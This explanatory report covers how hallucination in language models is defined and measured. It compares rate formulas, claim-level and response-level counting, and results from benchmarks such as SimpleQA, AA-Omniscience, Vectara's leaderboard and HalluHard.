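# Standardised Evaluation of Hallucination Risk and Uncertainty in Language Models

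## What counts as a hallucination, and what would a measurement standard contain?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini run on these models. Much of their output is accurate, but some is false or unsupported by a document the user supplied, and it reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers call such output hallucination and have built many tests to measure how often it happens. The percentages differ from test to test, partly because the tests count different things.

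A question put to AI assistants in May 2025 illustrates the difficulty. In a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, members asked four assistants news questions, including "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died that April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each produced a reply naming Francis. Copilot's reply also gave the date of his death. ChatGPT's reply correctly added that Francis was the first pope from Latin America and the first Jesuit pope, but the source it cited for this was the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster that had asked the question.

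People could reasonably disagree about how many hallucinations these replies contain. A fact-checker would simply mark the naming of Francis as false. Someone who studies how models learn might object that the statement was true when the training text was written, so the model is out of date, a different fault with a different remedy. An editor might worry more about the sentence on Latin America, because the page cited for it is unrelated to the claim. EBU's web summary of the study mentions "hallucinated and/or outdated information", which implies that they are separate, but does not explain how to distinguish them.

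### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

A hallucination, in the broad sense that covers most usage, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the source supplied to it does not support. Researchers usually discuss false statements under the name "factuality" and unsupported ones under "faithfulness". A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond a text that the model received with the question, such as an article to summarise or pages that a search tool retrieved.

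Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can easily conflict. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article that calls a Taylor Swift album *1988 (Taylor's Version)* instead of *1989 (Taylor's Version)*. A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the article but false, while one that silently corrects the year is true but unfaithful. A tester who checks against the article would therefore mark the two summaries in the opposite way from a tester who checks against real-world facts.

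The term "hallucination" first referred to output that was unfaithful to a source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the source, and then to summarisation, where it covered anything the document did not support, even if it happened to be correct. As models became more capable, researchers also began to use the word for false statements in general. Both usages are still current. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives, and it answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general question answering might not, because it is true.

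They propose that every tester declare three things in advance: a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model could observe) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Given a reference world W and a policy P, each claim c in a response to an input x has a status T(x, c) of true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if T(x, c) is false for at least one claim. The answer about Holmes is a hallucination if the passage overrides outside knowledge, but not if the policy is reversed. These declarations let a reader see when two published rates rest on different choices, though they don't settle which policy testers ought to choose.

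### Where the definitions diverge

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the shortest definition in wide circulation: "plausible but false statements generated by language models". When OpenAI's researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Few people would dispute that these were hallucinations, but the definition also covers outdated answers, such as naming Francis as the current Pope.

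A wrong answer might not count as a hallucination in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test developed at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *HalluLens* compares a response with what the model had access to, either in training or in its input, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter. Suppose a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. If a model is given a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games did take place there.

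This separation is practical because a model with stale facts needs newer information, whereas a model that invents things needs to detect when a question exceeds its knowledge and decline to answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation, on the ground that judging factuality requires an outside authority while judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. The weakness is that outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by building questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that do not exist. Whether the Pope answers count as hallucinations would depend on whether the assistant had retrieved current pages before replying, which a user may have no way of knowing. Copilot's reply,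 which included the date of death, looks like a hallucination on either definition.

Two papers that each report a rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may be measuring different things. In the older terminology, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data.

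In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) of the University of California, Berkeley, define a hallucination as any statement "presented without qualifying language" that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Unverified statements include those with no source and those whose source does not support them, so a correct but uncited account of who may vote in California would count. The definition exempts qualified statements, such as a reply that certain symptoms could be a sign of one illness but could also point to another, presumably even if both suggestions are wrong.

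Counting unverified statements as hallucinations can penalise expert answers, as the Berkeley researchers found. They assembled 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis, took a political practitioner's and a physician's answers as the truth, and generated rival answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Software then scored all the answers on twelve measures. In medicine, the physician scored as considerably more prone to hallucination than the model. His answers were dense with factual claims (14.93 on that measure, against 4.97 for the model) and contained no references to sources (0 against 1.78). When the researchers pressed him on what he would cite, he replied "med school". Norman and colleagues conclude, surely rightly, that the measures were at fault. The study was small, with one physician and an old model, but a newer model would not remove a flaw in the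 scoring. The scoring was automatic, whereas the definition calls for a human expert, but both count a missing citation against the answer.

The exemption for qualified statements has more support. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, point out that nearly everything a current model generates is fluent, so the word "plausible" no longer excludes much. They would reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers that express no doubt, because these give the reader no cue to check. They audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that they had done so in their own work.

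Kim and colleagues' own labelling scheme goes further. The tester rewords a question about ten ways, without adding hints, and can also vary the instructions. If the original answer was wrong but some version gets a correct one, the error is a "semantic illusion", meaning the model can reach the fact but applies it inconsistently. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If no version gets a correct answer and at least one gets an expression of doubt, the question is classed as uncertainty, not hallucination. Oddly, this last rule means that a confident false answer to the user's original question is not counted if some rewording would have produced "I don't know". The rule is sensible for diagnosing a model, but much less so for telling users how often it will mislead them.

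Some researchers would drop the term "hallucination". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a philosophical objection that the term misdescribes the failure, since a model is indifferent to truth and does not misperceive anything. It also cites a 2024 review by Maleki and colleagues, who searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage of the term.

### How a test works

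Testers follow much the same procedure whatever definition of hallucination they adopt. They collect questions, usually each with a reference answer or a source document, and run them through the model. A grader, either a person or another model, compares each response with the reference and marks it. The testers then combine the marks into a score.

The broadcasters' study is fairly typical, except that it relied on journalists' judgement where many tests have a fixed answer key. Twenty-two broadcasters put 30 core questions, drawn from ones audiences had asked, to four assistants. This could have yielded 2,760 responses; after exclusions, the journalists graded 2,709 and found significant accuracy problems in 20% of them. The exclusions included refusals to answer, but leaving these out can hardly have changed the result, because the assistants refused only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions,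 which included each broadcaster's own additions.

Elsewhere it would matter a great deal. An abstention is a response that declines to answer, for example "I don't know", and some models abstain often. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

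A score that reports only correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Yet o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers.

Such tests involve two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Model confidence is a number or phrase, such as "70% sure" or "probably", that expresses how likely a single answer is to be correct. Measurement uncertainty applies to the score of the whole test. It is the range within which the true hallucination rate probably lies, given a limited sample and imperfect graders. If 20 answers in a sample of 100 are false, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily produce 15 or 26 false answers. A model might express complete confidence in every answer while the tester has only a rough idea of how many are wrong.

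### From benchmark to standard

A benchmark is one set of questions with a score. SimpleQA is one of a great many. Qi and colleagues searched work published between January 2020 and July 2025, surveyed 105 methods for evaluating hallucination automatically, and described the field as fragmented. Nearly half of the methods (46.7%) came with their own dataset or benchmark. Datasets also label errors differently, and there is no standard way to convert one set of labels into another. In some, the grader marks a whole summary as consistent or inconsistent, while in others the grader marks the exact words at fault. One dataset sorts errors into evident and subtle conflicts with the source, another into questionable, benign and unwanted ones, and a third, on traffic incidents, into none, mild and severe.

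A more serious problem is that the methods often disagree. The survey, citing Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), reports that automatic measures of hallucination often correlate only weakly with each other and behave inconsistently across datasets. A model's apparent performance can therefore depend more on the choice of measure than on the model. This is the strongest reason for a standard, because a hospital or newspaper comparing two published hallucination rates can't tell whether a difference comes from the models or the measures.

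A measurement standard is an agreement about how to measure, and many different benchmarks could follow the same one. It would need to define hallucination, including whether outdated answers, true claims without citations and hedged guesses count. It would need a sampling method, because the same model will probably have different hallucination rates on thirty questions that audiences ask about the news and thirty written to trip models up. It would also specify who or what grades the responses, against which reference, and how to treat abstentions. Testers would have to publish all of this in a common report format, along with the measurement uncertainty and the set of answers or claims used as the denominator of the hallucination rate.

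Qi and colleagues consider a one-size-fits-all approach untenable so far. In a medical summary, "50mg" in place of "15mg" could be disastrous, so a grader has to check every item. In fiction, invention is the point. A legal summary that adds an accurate principle from outside the document is unfaithful to it, but may be more useful as a result. Qi and colleagues still call for unified annotation schemes. The two positions are compatible if the standard specifies what testers must declare and how they must report it, and leaves the choice of questions to people who know the field.

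Even agreement on vocabulary is still some way off. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a draft from the two main international standards bodies, would add generative AI to their existing standard on AI terminology. The draft, on which voting closed in November 2025, has new entries for "large language model", "prompt" and "token" but none for "hallucination", although a later passage recommends retrieving relevant documents to mitigate hallucinations.

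## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

After a grader has marked every response, testers calculate the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by a total. Common formulas use different totals, and this choice can determine which of two models looks more reliable.

Short factual questions usually have three possible marks. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* lists them as correct, incorrect and not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, adds a fourth mark, "partially correct", in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give the example of a question about the heating value of a fuel. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.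 Their instructions to the grader, however, treat "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version "1.5.0".

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. If a test has no mark for partly correct answers, p is zero.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| All-questions rate | i / (c + p + i + a) |
| Attempted-only rate | i / (c + p + i) |
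| Non-correct rate | i / (p + i + a) |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) |

These labels are descriptive. In the literature, each of the three rates goes by the name "hallucination rate".

The all-questions rate is the chance that a question to the model will get a false answer. It is the natural choice for a deployer who wants to know how many false answers will reach users, provided the users' questions resemble those in the test.

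The attempted-only rate is the share of a model's answers that are false. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which tests eleven models on multiple-choice questions, multiplies this rate by coverage, the share of questions a model answers instead of abstaining, to get the all-questions rate. If a model answers 40% of questions and gets half of those wrong, it gives a false answer to 20% of all questions. The attempted-only rate means little without coverage, because a model could answer one easy question in a thousand correctly, abstain on the rest and have an attempted-only rate of zero.

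A hallucination rate can also depend on things outside the model. *KG-Guard* (2026), a paper on systems that look up answers in a database of linked facts, splits its attempted-only rates by whether the retrieved part of the database contained the right answer. When it did, 38–47% of the answers given were hallucinations. When it didn't, any answer counted as a hallucination, so the rate was 100% by definition. A single rate for the whole system would therefore depend heavily on how often retrieval failed.

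Artificial Analysis publishes the non-correct rate as its hallucination rate, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* keeps the same formula. The rate covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. It is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants' memory, uses nearly the same formula but describes the denominator as "incorrect responses", which must include refusals for the formula to make sense.

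The non-correct rate is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the other 61% of questions, so GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all questions. The rate can also be higher for a very accurate model than for one that gets nothing right. A model with 99 correct answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100%, while a model with no correct answers, 50 wrong ones and 50 abstentions has a rate of 50%.

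The net score combines right and wrong answers in one number between −100 and 100. A model scores zero if it gives as many correct answers as incorrect ones, or if it abstains on every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have come fourth of the 36 they tested. Each wrong answer cancels one right answer, but many other penalties are possible.

### How the ranking can reverse

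Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 20 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All-questions rate | 20% | 30% |
| Attempted-only rate | 22% | 60% |
| Non-correct rate | 67% | 38% |
| Net score | +50 | −10 |

Model A is better than model B on every measure except the non-correct rate, where it is much worse. A failed to answer 30 questions correctly and abstained on 10 of them, which leaves 20 false answers. B failed on 80 and abstained on 50, which leaves 30. B abstained on a larger share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, but it failed on so many more that it still produced more false answers.

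B might be preferable if another tool could take over whenever the model abstained. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit this arrangement. In this example, though, A would still be the better choice, because even if the tool answered every abstained question correctly, B's users would receive 30 false answers, compared with 20 for A's. The non-correct rate is useful for studying how a model behaves, but it is a poor measure of how often users will be misled.

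Leaving partial answers aside, the three rates can rank two models differently only if the models differ in how many questions they answer correctly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.80% of questions correctly, but Llama abstained far more often and hallucinated on 30.00% of questions, compared with 58.67% for Gemma. Llama therefore has the lower hallucination rate whichever total is used as the denominator. This suggests checking models' accuracy figures before comparing their published hallucination rates.

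### The formulas applied to SimpleQA

With real results, changing how the rate is calculated may not reverse the ranking of two models, but it can still greatly change the gap between them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how two OpenAI models from 2025 did on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The prompts did not mention how answers would be scored. The first three rows below are the paper's results, and the rest are calculated from them.

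| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong (all-questions rate) | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Attempted-only rate | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Non-correct rate | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

GPT-5-mini is better on all four measures, although o4-mini again has slightly more correct answers. o4-mini hallucinates 3.7 times as often by the all-questions rate and 3.9 times as often by the non-correct rate, but only 1.4 times as often by the attempted-only rate. GPT-5-mini produced far fewer false answers mainly because it answered far fewer questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right, which a user would not guess from the 20.8% figure alone. Both net scores are negative, so either model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

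The counts can vary for the same model. OpenAI's earlier results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, apparently the same model, included fewer abstentions. This difference hardly affected the attempted-only rate, which was 54% in the earlier results and 57% in those above, but it changed the non-correct rate, which was 33% in the earlier results and 25% in those above.

All four formulas also assume that an abstention contains no falsehood. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, casts some doubt on this. In a manual review of 64 abstentions, 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of the 64 (17.2%) contained something false or made up. The sample is small and the questions are unusual, but any of the formulas would count a response as a success if it began "I'm not aware of that" and then invented a related fact. Some tests may also fail to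 identify abstentions reliably. *MedMemoryBench* searches for common phrases, so a refusal in unusual words could count as a hallucination.

### Counting errors in long answers

A response of several paragraphs may contain dozens of factual claims, so a single mark of correct or incorrect doesn't describe it well. Testers can instead calculate the share of claims that are false, or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. They can also count only the responses with at least one serious error, which requires them to judge what is serious.

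OpenAI used two of these units in a chart for the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The order of the last two models depends on the unit. o3 has slightly fewer incorrect claims than GPT-4o but slightly more responses with a major incorrect claim, and these differences are small enough that they could be noise. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is not noise, but its apparent size also depends on the unit. Incorrect claims fell by a factor of 2.8, and responses with a major incorrect claim fell by a factor of 4.6.

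The column for correct claims is needed because a model can lower either rate by changing how much it writes. Writing less can lower the rate per response, since a short reply has fewer places to go wrong, and adding safe claims can lower the rate per claim. For example, a reply with one false dose among ten claims has a claim-level rate of 10%. Adding ten correct claims of common knowledge would halve that rate without correcting the dose.

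The hallucination rate also depends on how the grader divides text into claims. "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912" is half right, because she won the second prize in 1911. A grader who treats the sentence as one claim records an error rate of 100%, while one who splits it into two claims records 50%.

The number of hallucinations found in the same set of answers can vary widely with the unit counted. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert audit of answers about heart disease, which confirmed 284 individual hallucinations across 59 rows of the audit table and 39 questions. Any of these three figures could appear in a headline as the number of hallucinations found, although the largest is about seven times the smallest.

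Even one developer's response-level figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, counts responses with at least one major factual error, on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts responses with any error, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in normal use. Comparing the two cards' figures would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the models had improved.

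### From a rate per claim to a rate per response

A model with a low error rate per claim can still have a high error rate per response. If each claim has a probability q of being false, and errors are independent, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 1% error rate and 50 claims, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.2 card that the model, with browsing enabled, had a hallucination rate below 1% in five subject areas including law and finance, but did not specify whether this was the share of claims or of responses. If it is the share of claims, a long legal memo could still have a substantial chance of containing a mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* states that error rates are far lower per claim than per response because most responses contain many claims.

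The 39% is only a rough estimate, because errors in the same response are unlikely to be independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong together. Some topics are also much harder than others, so errors will cluster in responses about them. If 1% of claims are false and each response contains 50 claims, the average is half an error per response. At that same rate per claim, the share of responses containing an error could range from 1%, if every claim in those responses were false, to 50%, if no response contained more than one error.

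Evidence from repeated answers suggests that hallucinations are strongly bunched. *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* (2024) had six agents, in effect separate runs of a model, answer each question. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, 9.4% of individual answers were hallucinations. If errors were independent, at least one of the six agents would have hallucinated on about 45% of questions, but this happened on only 25.5%. All six hallucinated on 1.2% of questions, compared with fewer than one in a million expected under independence. Claims within one answer may behave differently from separate answers to the same question, but it would be surprising if they were less connected.

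OpenAI's GPT-5 chart also suggests that errors bunch together in some responses, though less clearly. The figures for o3 imply roughly nine claims per response, of which 12.7% were incorrect. If errors were independent, about 70% of responses would contain at least one incorrect claim, but in the chart 22.0% contain a major one. Some of that gap must come from leaving out minor errors and some probably comes from bunching, but the published numbers do not show how much each contributes.

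Percentage improvements do not convert from one unit to the other either, so testers who want both rates have to measure each separately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. A response that goes from three errors to two still counts as a response with an error.

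## What do today's benchmarks test, and what do they find?

Current hallucination tests mostly use one of four settings: answering short questions from memory, summarising a document, holding a conversation with cited sources, or responding to prompts like those a developer's customers type. Developers run the last kind privately. A good result in one setting poorly predicts results in the others, and the choice of questions within a setting can change a model's hallucination rate several-fold.

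### Recall from memory

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) set the pattern for tests of recall. Each question has one short, indisputable answer that should not change over time, which makes grading fairly easy. SimpleQA is still useful for studying models without tools, but it is too easy for models that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% of the questions right. SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, so later models have almost no room to improve.

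AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, is a harder test of the same kind. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Whereas people wrote SimpleQA's questions, Jackson and colleagues used an automated system built on GPT-5 to write theirs from official documentation and other authoritative publications. The system then removed or reworded ambiguous questions. For instance, it reworded "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also checked that the questions were difficult by trying them on leading models. The resulting rates therefore apply to facts that only a specialist would be likely to know, and a model's rate on everyday questions should be much lower.

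The models get no documents or tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly. A model that answers wrongly has either failed to follow this instruction or misjudged its knowledge. The grader is lenient towards openly doubtful guesses. For example, it marks a reply as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet.

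At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. The table uses the non-correct rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The last column and the non-correct rate for Claude 4.1 Opus are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Correct | Non-correct rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
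| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave the fewest wrong answers of these four because it abstained often. Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among the more reliable models, but only relative to the others in the test, since it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

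The best model also depended on the subject, so a hospital choosing from the overall ranking could easily pick the wrong one. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in the science category.

The hallucination rate can mislead when a model's knowledge improves, because it covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release in 2026, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the 43% it failed to answer correctly), compared with about 49% for GPT-5.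 Its hallucination rate was still higher than GPT-5's, which was 81%, because it was slightly more likely to guess when it lacked the answer.

### The 2026 version of AA-Omniscience

In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy to separate the models, added new questions, and corrected faulty ones. It warns that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Artificial Analysis (2026) had also updated AA-Omniscience and other tests in August, and reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly.

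The leading scores on version 1.1 are far higher than those at the original launch, even though its questions are harder for most models. Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score in November 2025 was 4.8. The exact size of the improvement is unknown, but it is almost certainly large.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached their scores in very different ways. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

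| Model | Correct | Wrong | Non-correct rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly in the test, about nine more per hundred than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who can't would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

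Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. On the original questions, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 was 17%, for Grok 4.20. But Argon was not among the top three on net score. Its net score was no higher than 46, so with such a low hallucination rate it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It abstained or gave only a partial answer on most of the rest, so it would be cautious but frustrating to use for work that resembles the test.

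### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Many business uses of language models depend less on memory than on sticking to a given text. Vectara, a company that sells tools for document search and hallucination detection, has run a public leaderboard measuring this ability since 2023. The top models' scores eventually became very similar, so Vectara rebuilt the test with harder material. The new set has more than 7,700 unpublished articles, up from 1,000, and some run to 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. About half are complex. Vectara's example of an easy text is a first-person news article about panic attacks, and its example of a hard one is a passage from a technical manual about how an electronic device starts up.

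Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a summary that uses only the information in the article and draws no inferences. The summary must be no longer than a fifth of the original. Vectara's own detection model then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara leaves articles that the model declines to summarise out of the hallucination rate, but reports the share that the model did summarise.

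Some of the best-known models did surprisingly badly when Vectara launched the new version in late 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro was still among the top three entries for accuracy on AA-Omniscience the following April, so recalling facts accurately evidently doesn't make a model faithful to a text.

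Vectara does not explain why the stronger models did worse. They may add background knowledge or draw conclusions, both of which the prompt forbids, or they may write longer summaries, which have more opportunities for error. Fan and colleagues object to this kind of test in general, because it measures whether a model obeys an instruction to use only the given text as well as its tendency to make things up. This matters to a researcher studying why models hallucinate, but less to a law firm that needs a summary of a witness statement, where any addition is a fault whatever caused it. The firm would still want to know whether the additions were true and how serious they were, and Vectara's rate measures neither. A long summary with one unsupported adjective could count the same as one that reversed the article's conclusion.

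Vectara also has a commercial interest, since its announcement recommends the company's own detection and correction products. A similar concern applies to FACTS, a group of tests from Google DeepMind that covers faithfulness to documents among other things. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google both designed the test and had the top-scoring model. However, FACTS uses outside material such as Wikipedia, keeps some of its questions private and accepts models from other developers. These precautions make it harder for any developer to train a model on the test, but they can't rule out a subtler advantage, such as Google choosing the kinds of task that its models already do well.

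### Conversation with citations

HalluHard, published by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, is closer to how people use assistants for research. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse. He told a witness the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the model has to explain whether the witness's testimony is admissible. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

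Outside programming, another model grades each response by extracting its claims and searching the web for evidence. Unlike some earlier automatic graders, which use only search-engine snippets, it can open the cited sources and read them in full, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as described and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a false claim about SimpleQA. The claim cites the real SimpleQA paper with the correct details, but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's reference answers are not supposed to change over time. A reader who looked up the reference would find a genuine paper and might well not check whether it supports the claim.

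The grader uses a different method for the programming questions because the responses rarely cite anything. It marks the whole response as a hallucination if any part of it tries to install, import or call something that does not exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the popular Python library pandas.

The rates were high for every model tested. This table gives the hallucination rates, in percent, of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

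| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but the model did slightly worse on programming with search than without it. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law with search. The average is hard to interpret because it combines three per-claim rates with a per-response rate for programming.

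Search was much better at preventing invented references than at preventing false descriptions of real ones. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest this was partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. For Claude Opus 4.5, unsupported content fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, so some of Claude's advantage probably came from choosing sources that were easier to read. That choice is often sensible, but it is of limited use to a researcher who needs the original paper.

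Mistakes also carried over between turns. Depending on the model, 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first response reappeared later, and hallucination rates generally rose over the conversation when models had to cite sources. A single-question test would not detect this. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the conversations moved from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a particular function.

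Letting a model reason before it answers had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at around 45% regardless of how much it reasoned. More reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more references, and so more claims that could be wrong.

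These percentages are best read as showing how often a model's citations can be trusted, and for that purpose a hallucination rate of 30% is still bad. They do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, and a model without web search has to produce its citations from memory. The rates for law, research and medicine also cover only claims that came with a reference, so uncited falsehoods apparently are not counted. The grader is a model too, though in a small check it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of judgements about content.

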